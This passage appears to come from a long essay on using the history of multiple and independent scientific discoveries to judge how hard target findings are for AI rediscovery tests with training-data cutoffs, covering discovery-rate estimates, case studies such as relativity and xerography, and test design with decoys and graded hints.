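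They support this by showing that a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference belong to the same field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for fields chosen at random. But nearly any paper is likely to share a field with the work it draws on, so the comparison should have been with ordinary papers and their references. The fields are also as broad as molecular biology, so two papers in the same field can answer different questions.

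One of their examples shows that two papers can displace the same predecessor without being independent. In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick replaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's mistaken three-stranded model of DNA with the double helix. Li and colleagues write that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently in the same year. But Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements without her knowledge, and all four published in the same issue of *Nature* after Franklin had seen the model. An earlier draft of Franklin's shows that she had reached a two-stranded helix by herself, but it lacked the specific pairing of bases that suggests how DNA copies itself. So the discovery was probably close in 1953, but the two papers are not independent discoveries of it.

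Papers that displace the same predecessor may also be years apart, since Li and colleagues describe no limit on the time between them. A scientist who publishes ten years after a rival has had time to learn from the rival's work.

A long tail means that a few predecessors have many successors, which we would expect if a few problems were popular. Even if every group were a true multiple, the tail would not show that breakthroughs are inevitable, because the researchers started from 12,564 successful papers and so left out the problems that nobody solved. It also doesn't show that most breakthroughs are multiples. If the 624 multiples are groups drawn from those papers, with an average of three papers each, they account for about 15% of the total.

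A fairer test of inevitability would start with problems instead of solutions. In 1900, for example, David Hilbert published a list of 23 unsolved problems in mathematics. A historian could take lists like this and count how many people independently solved each problem, including the problems that nobody solved, which lists of discoveries leave out. Such a test would still cover only questions that someone had already thought to ask.

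### Where the disruption index misses duplicates

The index can also miss near-duplicates. In 1995 Wolfgang Ketterle's team cooled sodium atoms until they merged into a single quantum state, a Bose–Einstein condensate. Eric Cornell and Carl Wieman had done the same with rubidium a few months earlier, and the three men later shared a Nobel Prize. Ketterle's paper scores −0.017, which puts it in the bottom 6% of all papers. Li and colleagues say the score is low because the paper confirmed an old theory.

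Another likely reason is that Ketterle's team cited the rubidium paper. Suppose that 100 later papers cite the second of two such discoveries, that 80 of them also cite the first, and that another 100 cite the second paper's references but not the paper itself. The second paper then scores (20 − 80) / 200 = −0.3, however original the work was. Because papers published at nearly the same time often cite each other, the index is least reliable for simultaneous discoveries, the cases it would need to identify for a count of multiples.

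*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2026) proposes a measure that depends less on any single citation. A computer follows many random paths through the citation network and uses them to give each paper two positions on a kind of map, one reflecting the earlier work the paper draws on and the other reflecting the later work that draws on it. A paper is disruptive if its two positions are far apart. Two papers are candidates for a simultaneous discovery if their positions for later work nearly coincide, which means later scientists used them in much the same way.

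According to Kim and colleagues, the measure reliably identifies Nobel Prize-winning papers as well as simultaneous discoveries. It would be a good way to search millions of papers for candidates that no historian has listed. Someone would still have to read each pair of papers to check whether the discoverers had been in contact. Like Bikard's pairs, the candidates include only published work that others noticed.

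## Estimating how far a given finding followed from what was known

The frequency studies give averages over thousands of findings, but a tester needs a figure for one target. A useful one is the discovery rate, the chance per year that someone independently makes the finding while it remains unpublished. If the chance of a second discovery within a window of w years is q, then:

discovery rate = −ln(1 − q) / w

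chance of rediscovery within T years = 1 − e^(−rate × T)

Clancy does a similar calculation for the average paper. Suppose a rival has a 3% chance of publishing first during a one-year project, and this risk stays the same every year even if the scientist drops the project. The chance that someone else makes the discovery within 20 years is then 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. If the yearly chance is 10%, which Clancy uses to illustrate important work, the 20-year chance is about 88%.

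The length of the window in which a rival could make the same discovery matters as much as the percentage. If the 3% applies to a two-year project, the chance of rediscovery within 20 years falls to 26%. The window is much shorter in Hill and Stein's protein data, because a rival counts only if it finishes while the first team's structure is still hidden, which is usually two to six months. They counted a second discoverer for about 2.5% of structures. With a four-month window, that is about 7.5% a year, or a 77% chance of rediscovery within 20 years. If the same 2.5% applied to a full year, the chance would be only 39%. The higher figure assumes that as many teams would be close to finishing in any later year, which is doubtful for a fashionable protein.

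These figures assume a constant rate. Clancy points out that a missed finding may become easier to make as knowledge around it grows, or harder as researchers move on to other things. Suppose the chance of discovery is 1% a year for ten years and then 20% a year for the next ten, because someone has invented a better instrument. The chance over the 20 years is about 90%, close to the 88% for a steady 10% a year, but an AI system with a cutoff at the start of the period faces a much harder task than the steady rate would suggest.

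Testers also can't apply an average rate to each finding. If 90% of findings have a rate of 1% a year and the rest have a rate of 21%, the average is 3%. At that average rate, other people would repeat about 45% of the findings within 20 years, but with the actual mix of rates they would repeat only about 26%. The long tails in *Is Science Inevitable?* are a sign that real rates vary at least this much.

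### Allowing for the number of searchers

The discovery rate describes a whole field, while an AI system in a single run of a test is more like one researcher. To compare them, testers have to divide the rate by the number of people who were looking:

discovery rate = number of searchers × rate per searcher

*Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proves a version of this for AI systems that search in parallel. If each branch has a small and similar chance of success per round, running K branches cuts the expected time to the first discovery by roughly a factor of K. The proof assumes that the branches succeed or fail independently, given their shared history. Scientists in the same field have read the same textbooks and tend to dismiss the same ideas, so doubling the size of a field probably less than doubles its discovery rate.

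The correction can reverse the apparent order of two targets, as in this invented example:

| | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Searchers | 5,000 | 3 |
| Years of searching | 10 | 10 |
| Independent discoverers | 5 | 1 |
| Discoveries per year in the whole field | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Discoveries per searcher per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Chance that one searcher succeeds in ten years | 0.1% | 28% |

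A list of multiple discoveries would include A, which had five discoverers, and leave out B, even though B was over 300 times easier for anyone who tried. The estimate of B's rate is unreliable because it rests on a single discovery, but even if the true rate were 20 times lower, B would still be far easier than A.

Historians rarely know how many people were trying to make a given discovery. The mechanical reaper, one of the examples in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025), is an exception. Inventors in England and Scotland alone made more than 30 attempts between 1786 and 1831, so most people who tried did not succeed. Cyrus McCormick first operated his reaper in 1831, and both Obed Hussey and Patrick Bell had machines before McCormick's became established. Counting only these three inventors would make the reaper look easier to invent than it was.

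Searchers for a theory are harder to count, because nobody has to build anything. Thousands of astronomers knew about the drift in Mercury's orbit, but very few were trying to replace Newton's law of gravity. Testers could count the people who published on the specific problem, then add those whose letters or notebooks show that they worked on it. They should also expect the searchers to differ greatly in ability. If one person in the field is a hundred times as likely to succeed as the rest, the average rate per searcher won't match anyone's actual chance of success.

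### Publication, contact and new instruments

Fast publication reduces the number of duplicates. Clancy describes a study of American patent applications, which the patent office used to keep secret until it granted a patent. From 2000 it disclosed most applications after 18 months, and the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. The effect may be larger in science, where researchers follow new papers in their field closely. For calibration, w should therefore be the time during which others could not have known of the finding. If a result appeared online after two weeks, the absence of duplicates is almost no evidence that it was difficult, but it is much better evidence if the result stayed unpublished for 20 years.

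Contact between researchers has the opposite effect. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but according to Potter, Hancock apparently started only after he obtained a sample of Goodyear's rubber and worked out how it was made. Peter Durand apparently just took Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food and patented it in another country. Searches for multiples in citation data can also pick up single discoveries. Among the ten papers on which their measure and the disruption index disagreed most, Kim and colleagues found independent discoveries but also single discoveries that the same authors had published in two parts.

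A new instrument can make a previously impossible finding easy. Thomas Harriot, Johannes Fabricius, Christoph Scheiner and Galileo all observed sunspots through telescopes within about two years of the telescope's first astronomical use in 1609, though Chinese astronomers had been recording the largest spots by eye for centuries. Four discoverers in two years suggests a very high rate of discovery, but that rate doesn't measure how close European astronomers were to the finding in 1600, before they had telescopes.

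When only one group has an instrument, an easy finding can look like a singleton. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911 when he cooled mercury with liquid helium and its electrical resistance vanished. He had first liquefied helium three years earlier, and his laboratory in Leiden was the only one that could do so until 1923. Measuring the resistance of cold metals was an obvious use of liquid helium, so any other laboratory that had it would probably have made the discovery soon.

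### Near misses and the time between discoveries

Near misses provide evidence about findings with only one successful discoverer. Potter looked for them among about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically important. He counted an earlier description if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, and a failed attempt if it was based on a sound idea. Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 transistor patent counts, although suitable materials did not yet exist. So does Wilhelm Ostwald's failed attempt to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, the approach that later worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch.

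On this basis, 105 of the inventions (55%) involved more than one person or group, and in 72 (38%) more than one succeeded or came close. These shares are far higher than those in the frequency studies, partly because the list contains only famous inventions. Potter also had to make many judgment calls, and he generally accepted historians' claims that inventors were independent.

A finding can be hard even when many people came close to it. If ten people went most of the way and all stopped at the same place, the earlier steps were easy, but the remaining step may have been very hard. A tester should note where each person stopped and, if possible, treat the missing step as a separate target.

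The time between two independent discoveries of the same finding gives a rough estimate of the rate of rediscovery. If the second came t years after the first, the simplest estimate is 1/t per year. Even if the rate is constant, this estimate is extremely uncertain. The 90% interval runs from about 0.05/t to 3/t, so a gap of 15 years is compatible with any rate from 0.3% to 20% a year. If nobody repeats the finding in t years, the rate is probably below 3/t and could be as low as zero.

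Very short gaps between discoveries often indicate a common cause. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers on the telephone at the patent office on 14 February 1876. If the chance of a second inventor turning up were a steady 10% a year, the chance of one turning up on the same day would be about 1 in 3,650. The coincidence is easier to explain if both men were responding to the same recent advances in telegraphy and hurrying because they knew they had rivals. The case is also famous because the gap was so short, so it isn't typical of the gaps between inventors.

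### Findings that were lost and found again

Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed their importance until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak all reported similar results. A 34-year gap gives a discovery rate of about 3% a year, but three reports in a few months hardly fit a constant rate. By the 1890s more biologists were interested in how single traits pass from parents to offspring, so more people were searching. Historians disagree about how much each of the three understood before he read Mendel's paper.

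Mendel's experiments required only a garden, patience and simple arithmetic, so a breeder could have done them centuries earlier. The delay suggests that few people thought to count offspring as Mendel did, rather than that the pattern was hard to see in the counts. A test question that gives a model Mendel's counts and asks it to explain them would therefore remove most of the difficulty.

A mathematical example has a longer record. A branching process describes a family in which each member leaves a random number of offspring, and it can be used to calculate the chance that the family dies out. *Re-inventing Willis* lists its discoverers:

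| Years | Discoverers |
|---|---|
| 1845–1847 | Bienaymé, Cournot |
| 1873–1875 | Galton and Watson |
| 1922 | Fisher |
| 1929–1930 | Erlang, Steffensen, Christensen |
| 1938 | Shockley and Pierce |
| 1941 | Flory |
| 1944 | Hawkins and Ulam |

There were six rediscoveries in almost a century, an average rate of about 6% a year. But four of the six came in the last 15 years of that period, when the same mathematics turned out to apply to electron multipliers, polymers and nuclear chain reactions as well as surnames. The rate rose because more people had a reason to ask the question. The discoveries also varied in quality, since Watson wrongly concluded that every surname eventually dies out.

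Lost results are probably the best evidence in the ordinary historical record, because publication did not stop others from looking. But historians mostly learn that a result was lost when someone finds it again. Results that nobody repeated are missing from the sample, so the rediscovery rates estimated from it are too high.

### Communities cut off from each other

The closest human equivalent to a rediscovery test occurs when two groups of scientists share a body of knowledge and then lose contact, so neither learns what the other finds afterwards. This happened in the First World War and the Cold War, and each time the two sides' research diverged.

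Mathematics during the Cold War shows why. From the 1930s Andrey Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory at Moscow State University. One of his students, Vladimir Arnold, solved Hilbert's thirteenth problem and helped to found symplectic topology, a branch of geometry. According to the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whose study Clancy describes, American mathematicians did much less work in these fields than one would expect from the size of their community, because they had no equivalent of Kolmogorov and Arnold. The Americans may have been capable of making the same discoveries, but fewer of them were working in these fields.

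After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians began citing Soviet work much more, but the total number of papers and their citations changed little. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may already have reached the United States, or that Americans may have found them independently.

He also proposes a way to find out, which is to take the 100 most cited Soviet papers that were unknown abroad and count how many had an American counterpart. Nobody seems to have done this, but it would give a much better baseline than a list of famous multiples, because it starts with a fixed set of findings and includes those that nobody repeated. If 40 of the 100 had a counterpart within 20 years, for example, the average discovery rate would be about 2.6% a year. Dividing by the number of American specialists in each field would give a rate per searcher.

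A much longer separation gives a more extreme result. Greek philosophers argued that the Earth is a sphere by the fourth century BC. Chinese astronomers kept excellent records but did not adopt the idea until Jesuit missionaries brought it to China around 1600, about 2,000 years later. If they never found it independently, the discovery rate was probably below 0.15% a year. That seems very low, since anyone on the coast could watch ships sink below the horizon. One possible explanation is that Chinese astronomers predicted the movements of the Sun and Moon mainly by calculating with numerical cycles. This method did not require them to know the Earth's shape, so few of them may have been trying to work it out.

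### Discoveries that nobody else was close to

People interested in how much one scientist can change history have looked for discoveries that would have come much later without their discoverer. Common candidates include Claude Shannon's information theory, Georg Cantor's set theory, Emmy Noether's theorem linking symmetries to conservation laws, and Barbara McClintock's discovery that some genes move within the genome. These are natural choices for test targets far from what was already known, but most look less isolated on closer inspection.

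Shannon's 1948 formula for the capacity of a noisy channel is a multiple, because Norbert Wiener and several engineers published similar formulas at about the same time. They lacked his proof that a sender can get messages through such a channel with almost no errors, as long as the rate of transmission stays below that capacity, so the theorem may still be a singleton. The closest earlier work, by Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, was about 20 years old, and that gap alone makes the whole theory seem like a clear singleton.

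The discovery of the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, is a weaker candidate. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson detected it by accident in 1964, while Robert Dicke's group at Princeton was building a receiver to look for it. If Penzias and Wilson had blamed the signal on their equipment and stopped investigating, the Princeton group would probably have found the radiation within a year or two.

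More generally, a true singleton is almost impossible to verify, because publication stops would-be rivals. The clearest test is a finding that was published and then ignored for decades, and McClintock's is one of the few. She described moving genes in maize around 1950, but most geneticists were sceptical or did not see the significance. Molecular biologists found similar elements in bacteria in the late 1960s, largely without her help. Her discovery was therefore perhaps 20 years early, which is impressive, but she was not the only one to make it.

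Even specialists disagree about which discoveries nobody else was close to making. Some include special relativity, because Lorentz and the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had the equations but did not grasp their significance. Others cite the same facts to argue that the theory was about to be discovered anyway.

### Four targets compared

No published AI test seems to calibrate its targets with multiples. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends historical reconstruction tasks like Hassabis's, but the difficulty of such tasks still has to be estimated. The closest method is in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which uses Good–Turing estimation to infer the chance of meeting something new from the number of things seen only once. If a tenth of the butterflies in a collection are the only ones of their species there, the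 next butterfly has about a 10% chance of belonging to a new species. The paper applies this to facts in a model's training data to estimate the model's capacity for discovery, rather than the difficulty of a target finding.

The comparison below is therefore a first attempt, and the estimates are judgments based on the histories.

#### Natural selection, with a cutoff of 1857

Darwin's delay in publishing makes the rediscovery rate for natural selection unusually easy to estimate. Wallace reached the idea independently 14 years after Darwin's unpublished essay of 1844, which implies a rate of about 7% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.4% to 21%.

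Others had come close to the theory of natural selection earlier, which makes the lower end of the range unlikely. William Wells used a form of natural selection to explain differences in human skin colour in an 1813 paper, and Patrick Matthew described the principle in an appendix to an 1831 book on timber for warships. Neither developed it into a general account of living things.

Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus, and both grew up, as Brooke notes, on an island full of industrial competition. An anonymous bestseller of 1844 had also already made evolution a subject of public discussion. These shared influences make them less independent than two random naturalists, but this is a limited problem for a test, because a model with an 1857 cutoff could be trained on Malthus and the bestseller too.

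There are two reasons for caution. The historian Peter Bowler argues that without Darwin, other theories of evolution would have dominated and natural selection would have become established much later. According to Ione, the joint presentation of Darwin's and Wallace's work in 1858 attracted little interest. People who heard the theory did not necessarily see what it could explain, so having the idea may have been easier than realising its importance.

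#### Special relativity, with a cutoff of 1904

By the end of 1904 Lorentz's equations were in print, and Joseph Larmor in Cambridge had published essentially the same ones in 1900. The remaining test is therefore whether an AI can arrive at Einstein's interpretation of the equations, which does without the ether.

Poincaré came closest to special relativity before Einstein. In 1902 he argued that there is no absolute time and that whether two distant events happen at once is a matter of convention. In June 1905, a few weeks before Einstein submitted his paper, Poincaré presented a corrected version of Lorentz's equations and worked out their mathematical structure. But as Djajadikerta (2026) points out in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Poincaré could not bring himself to discard the ether. He had little experimental reason to, since Lorentz's theory and Einstein's at first explained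 the known data about equally well.

Einstein wrote in a 1955 letter that special relativity was, in retrospect, "ripe for discovery in 1905", and added that he had not known of Lorentz's later work or of Poincaré's papers that built on it. Perhaps a few dozen physicists were working on the electrodynamics of moving bodies, and at least one of them had everything except the last step, which was to give up the ether. A younger physicist less attached to the ether would very probably have taken that step within 20 years. The counterargument is that Poincaré, the most capable mathematician in the field, worked very close to the answer for several years and still kept the ether.

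#### General relativity, with a cutoff of 1911

Hilbert submitted his paper on general relativity on 20 November 1915, and Einstein presented the final field equations on 25 November. Many accounts give the theory two discoverers. *Raytracing Black Holes with AI Accelerators* (2026), for instance, credits Einstein with it in 1915 and Hilbert "almost simultaneously". But Hilbert had heard Einstein's lectures in Göttingen that summer and corresponded with him throughout November. The printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, dated 6 December, also differ from the published version. Historians who studied the proofs in the 1990s concluded that Hilbert had not written down the final equations before Einstein, although part of a page is missing and the question is still disputed.

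Hilbert's work is therefore good evidence that only a short step remained by the summer of 1915, but it gives almost no evidence of how far the theory was from what was known in 1911, because he started from most of what Einstein had worked out in between.

Nordström's case is more informative. From 1912 he developed a theory of gravity that was compatible with special relativity, and in 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it could be expressed using curved spacetime. But the theory predicted that gravity does not bend light, and it gave the wrong direction for the drift of Mercury's orbit. So a second physicist reached a consistent relativistic theory of gravity, but not the right one. Astronomers could not check the light-bending prediction until 1919, so a model that proposed Nordström's theory in a test would have given a respectable answer by the standards of 1913.

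The absence of an independent discoverer is weak evidence, because so few people were trying. They included Einstein, Nordström, Max Abraham and Gustav Mie. If five rivals had spent an average of four years each on the problem, and each had been as quick as Einstein, who needed eight years from his idea of 1907, the chance that none succeeded would be about 8%. If each had been a fifth as quick, it would be 61%. The record shows that the rivals were slower than Einstein, but not by how much.

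In the 1950s and 1960s Robert Kraichnan, Richard Feynman and others derived Einstein's equations by another route, starting from particle physics and treating gravity as a force carried by a massless particle. They already knew the equations, so they did not discover them independently. Still, their work suggests that physicists might have reached the equations by the middle of the century without Einstein. A wait of 20 to 40 years is plausible, but a much shorter or longer one can't be excluded.

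#### Xerography, with a cutoff of 1936

Levine and colleagues suggested Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, or dry photocopying, as a target for talkie. The copier gives a plate an electric charge and shines an image of the document onto it. Where light falls, the plate conducts electricity and loses its charge. Powder then sticks to the dark areas, which are still charged, and the machine transfers it to paper.

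Harold Clark, an early Xerox employee, said that xerography "had practically no foundation in previous scientific work" and that its inventor, Chester Carlson, had combined obscure phenomena that nobody had connected before (quoted in the newsletter *Tedium*, Ernie 2016). Smithsonian Magazine reports that Carlson made the discovery alone in 1937 and that more than 20 large companies then turned it down. He produced his first image on 22 October 1938, according to the University of Rochester. *Xerography* (Mort 1994) describes the materials as a sulfur film and lycopodium powder, which is made of plant spores.

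Xerography looks like the most distant of the four targets, but the case for this is weaker than Clark made it sound. Another account in Smithsonian Magazine says that Carlson took substantial information and inspiration from the papers of Paul Selényi, a Hungarian physicist who had been recording images with electric charge and whom some people consider the father of xerography. The physical effects were also old. Georg Lichtenberg had made powder stick to patterns of charge in 1777, and Willoughby Smith had reported in 1873 that selenium conducts electricity better in light.

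The ingredients had been available for about 60 years. General relativity needed special relativity, so its wait was only about ten years. By this measure, the photocopier was much further ahead of its time than Einstein's theory of gravity. Most of this paradox arises because hardly anyone was looking for a way to copy documents with electricity. An article from Caltech explains that Carlson looked outside photography because it was so well understood that a lone inventor was unlikely to find anything important there. After that, he needed only a few years of spare-time work. The companies that refused his idea were judging whether it would sell, so their refusals do not show that it was hard to have.

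#### The ranking

The table ranks the targets from nearest to farthest for one well-informed person already working on the problem. The percentages are a separate estimate for the whole field.

| Target | Chance that someone else makes it within 20 years | Distance for one searcher | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity, from 1904 | 80–95% | Near | Whether others would have given up the ether |
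| Natural selection, from 1857 | 60–95% | Near | How many naturalists were looking for a mechanism |
| Xerography, from 1936 | 20–80% | Anywhere from near to distant | Almost no searchers, so almost no evidence |
| General relativity, from 1911 | 20–70% | Distant | Few searchers, and most were in contact with Einstein |

The first two could easily change places. There is considerably stronger evidence that general relativity was further away than either of them, because several able theorists worked on gravity and, without Einstein's help, got no closer than Nordström. Xerography is third mainly because no other position fits better, since its rank depends on the test question. It moves to the top of the table if the question mentions light, electric charge and powder, but may belong at the bottom if the question asks only for a useful invention.

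## Choosing, controlling and scoring the test items

If a model with a 1911 cutoff fails to find general relativity, testers have one result, on a target whose distance from the knowledge of 1911 they can judge only roughly. A better test would use dozens of targets, ranging from findings that several people made almost at once to findings with a single known discoverer. Misjudging the distance to any one target would then matter much less, and testers could check whether the model does better on findings that more people made independently.

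### Choosing the targets

The three targets that Levine and colleagues suggested for talkie vary widely in difficulty. The helicopter is hardly a target for a model with a 1930 cutoff. Paul Cornu briefly got one off the ground in 1907, and Étienne Oehmichen flew one around a one-kilometre circuit in 1924. Sikorsky's 1935 patent describes a main rotor with a small tail rotor that stops the body from spinning, but Boris Yuriev had proposed this arrangement in Russia by 1912. Most of the remaining work was engineering, which a model can't do by writing an answer.

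Gödel's incompleteness paper came out a few weeks after the cutoff, and Turing's machine would have been a shorter step if it had come out before. So few people were trying to invent xerography that the historical record is weak evidence of how hard it was. If talkie got one of the three right, the meaning of that score would depend on which one it was.

A finding with many discoverers can also be a poor test item. Between 1933 and 1949, engineers in four countries published the sampling theorem, which states how often one must measure a signal to reconstruct it exactly. But the mathematician E. T. Whittaker had published its central formula in 1915, so a model with a 1930 cutoff might reproduce the formula from its training data instead of deriving it.

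The table lists a few targets for a 1930 cutoff. The ranges for radar, switching circuits and linear programming come from the time between independent discoveries. The upper limit for Shannon's theorem comes from the 18 years after the cutoff in which nobody found it. The range for xerography is the earlier estimate converted to a yearly rate, and the range for Turing's machine is a judgment.

| Target | Independent discoverers | Discoveries per year in the whole field |
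|---|---|---|
| Radar: locating aircraft by radio echoes | Teams in eight countries, about 1934–1939, mostly in secret | 0.7–2.4 |
| An algebra for designing switching circuits | Nakashima, Shestakov and Shannon, about 1935–1938 | 0.1–1.6 |
| A precise definition of mechanical calculation | Church, Post and Turing, 1936 | 0.02–0.5 |
| Linear programming: finding the best plan under fixed limits | Kantorovich 1939, Dantzig 1947 | 0.006–0.4 |
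| Xerography | Carlson | 0.01–0.08 |
| Error-free messages through a noisy channel | Shannon, 1948 | 0–0.17 |

Radar and linear programming are especially useful because publication did little to prevent rediscovery. Governments kept their radar work secret, and the method Leonid Kantorovich developed in Leningrad was almost unknown in the West when George Dantzig devised his own. However, the rates describe the years around each discovery and may be too high for 1930.

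Six targets are enough to try out the procedure but not to reach a conclusion. If a model's true pass rate is 50% on near targets and 20% on distant ones, testers would need about 40 targets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Running the same few targets thousands of times would only give a more precise measure of the model's performance on those targets.

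### Must a target be derivable?

One existing benchmark makes distance from earlier knowledge a condition of entry. *The Singularity Gate* asks models to predict 104 "paradigm-breaking" findings published after their training cutoffs. It presents this as a version of Hassabis's test that researchers can run today. A finding has to meet six criteria:

1. Its content must be "derivable in principle", which means that pure reasoning could have reached it from what was publicly known at the model's cutoff. Follow-up work by the group that originated the framework is excluded.
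2. It first became public after the latest cutoff of any model in the test.
3. It overturns or substantially revises a prevailing view in its field.
4. No preprint, press release, talk or thesis disclosed it earlier.
5. The published abstract gives a single, well-defined answer.
6. The question has only one true answer, so that a model can't give a different correct finding from a neighbouring field.

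The checks for earlier disclosure are unusually thorough, covering conference slides and working papers that an ordinary search misses. The benchmark also estimates each model's real cutoff from its answers to questions about dated world events. The weak point is the first criterion, that a finding was derivable, because the benchmark gives no procedure for judging it. The judges have already read the answer, and most findings look derivable once someone has explained them.

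This makes the test circular. A correct prediction confirms that a finding was derivable, but if every model fails, the finding may have been impossible to derive without new data. The benchmark still counts the failure against the models, and even treats it as proof that a system is not ready for a "singularity" of autonomous discovery. Testers could avoid this circularity by asking the same questions of specialists who had not seen the papers, or by counting the groups that reached each finding independently.

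The wording of the questions can also give away the answer. Many are yes-or-no questions about whether a standard assumption holds, and the benchmark uses this format only where the published paper overturned the assumption. A model that always rejected the textbook answer would therefore get the direction right. The test should include questions where the textbook answer turned out to be correct.

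Neither the benchmark's website nor its paper names an author or institution, and the paper's sections on how the items were chosen and what the results mean are still notes marked "To draft". The best of five leading models from spring 2026 scored 17.75%, and no model got full marks on any item. The score multiplies two marks out of five, one for reasoning and one for the outcome, so it isn't the percentage of findings the model predicted. It also depends heavily on the instructions to the judges. When the benchmark's makers told them to reward only reasoning that anticipated the target paper's mechanism, the same model's average reasoning mark fell from 4.6 to 2.7. The criteria are useful as a checklist, but the scores are weak evidence until someone publicly takes responsibility for them.

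### Checking that the model could have succeeded

Each target needs its own competence check, using findings from before the cutoff. To reinvent the algebra of switching circuits, a model has to know what a relay does and how George Boole turned logic into algebra in the 1850s. If it can't explain both, its failure on the target isn't evidence about its ability to make discoveries. Testers should decide which targets to drop on these grounds before the run, so that they can't use the check to drop embarrassing failures afterwards.

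This check could eliminate most of the list. In Luo and colleagues' history quiz, talkie correctly explained and dated 34.5% of earlier events. If its accuracy on scientific facts were the same, it would get all three facts right for only about 4% of targets that required three unrelated facts (0.345³ ≈ 0.04). Testers could supply the missing facts in texts from the period, but they should count their choice of texts as a hint.

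Because the modern twin's training text contains the answers, its score on the same questions shows whether the questions and the grading work. If the twin can't produce the algebra of switching circuits when asked the test question, the question is probably too vague or models of this size can't put the answer into words. The results should then exclude the vintage model's failure on that target.

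### Decoys

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, which turned out not to exist, and dozens of other scientists soon reported seeing its effects. The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904 and secretly removed a prism that the experiment depended on, but the observers went on reporting the same results.

A decoy is a plausible but false theory from the period, like this one. Testers present its evidence as they would for a real target and check whether the model endorses the theory. A model that accepts 70% of the real targets and 65% of the decoys is mostly agreeing with whatever it reads.

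N-rays would suit a model with a cutoff at the end of 1903. The training data of a model with a 1930 cutoff could include accounts of Wood's visit, so its decoys should be questions that were still open in 1930, such as mitogenetic radiation. In 1923 the Russian biologist Alexander Gurwitsch reported that an onion root could make cells in a neighbouring root divide faster without touching it, and he attributed this to ultraviolet rays from living cells. Many laboratories reported similar effects, and most biologists gave up on the idea only in the later 1930s.

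The best decoys are rival explanations of the same evidence that a real target explains. Around 1930, physicists could not explain why radioactive nuclei emitted electrons with a wide range of energies. Niels Bohr suggested that energy might not be conserved. Wolfgang Pauli proposed in a private letter of December 1930 that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried away the missing energy. The letter should not be in the training data of a model with a 1930 cutoff, so testers can ask the model to explain the observation and see whether it proposes an unseen particle or abandons energy conservation.

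Some false theories had better evidence in their day than the true ones, so a model that endorses a decoy hasn't always reasoned badly. The model should get credit for proposing an experiment that would settle the matter, as Wood's did.

### Several cutoffs before the same discovery

Testers can also put the same question to models with different cutoffs, all earlier than the discovery. If success depends on accumulated knowledge, models with later cutoffs should succeed more often. For example, the Ranke-4B family includes models with cutoffs of 1929 and 1933, one before Gödel's paper and one after. If only the later model could define mechanical calculation, the result would suggest that Turing's machine depended on Gödel's work.

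None of the other series is ideal. Luo and colleagues mention families with a model for each year from 2000 to 2024, but these are too recent for most historical targets. Another series has cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, but its models have only 110 million parameters and are designed to fill in missing words rather than write answers.

It would be reassuring if success rose gradually as the models' training cutoffs approached the date of a discovery. A sudden jump could come from one crucial paper or from leaked text, so testers would need to search the text added at that cutoff. Equal success at every cutoff would suggest that the question gives the answer away, that leaked text reached all the models, or that the finding already followed from much older knowledge.

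Models compared across training cutoffs must otherwise be alike. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) rated the scientific ideas of 22 models and found that a later cutoff and a larger size were each associated with better ideas after controlling for the other (partial correlations of 0.74 for cutoff and 0.64 for size). GPT-1900 and *GPT-1905* are the same size, but the later model had nearly twice as much training text, so a difference between them could come from either the extra five years or the extra text.

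Training a separate model for every cutoff is expensive. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggests training one model in chronological order and splitting it at each cutoff. One branch continues on later text, while the other trains again on text from before the cutoff. This saves money and lets both branches receive the same amount of training, though Evans warns that the resulting models might be slightly worse.

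### Graded hints

A model that fails without help may still differ greatly from another that fails. Evans suggests giving a vintage model hints towards an insight and seeing whether it can fill in the blanks. For switching circuits, the levels could be:

- No hint: telephone engineers design relay circuits largely by trial and error. How could they do it better?
- Hint 1: look for a way to write a circuit as a formula.
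- Hint 2: each switch has only two states. Find separate rules for switches in series and in parallel.
- Hint 3: compare these rules with Boole's algebra of logic.

The score is the lowest level at which the model succeeds in, say, half of its attempts. In *AI Like It's 1930*, Bilder (2025) would bar researchers from using terms or ideas from after the cutoff in their prompts. That rule is good for the unassisted question, but hints have to break it to some extent. Hint 3 uses only terms from before the cutoff, but its writer had to know what Shannon found to choose Boole from all of mathematics.

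In the unlearning experiments of Zhao and colleagues, such a record helps show whether a model lacked an idea or had trouble carrying it out. Qwen3-4B Thinking never recovered the majority vote algorithm with no hint or a general hint, but it succeeded every time with step-by-step instructions, so it evidently lacked the idea but could carry it out. On Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every link of a network exactly once, it succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts even with step-by-step instructions, so it also had trouble carrying out the idea.

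More help doesn't always improve the result. Before unlearning, the same model solved 44.5% of the problems for the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, but only 1.6% when it had step-by-step instructions. Zhao and colleagues think the model misinterpreted the instructions instead of recalling a method it had already learned. Testers should therefore try every level of help, each in a fresh conversation, instead of stopping at the first success.

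### How many attempts, and who chooses?

If a model has a chance p of giving the right answer in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

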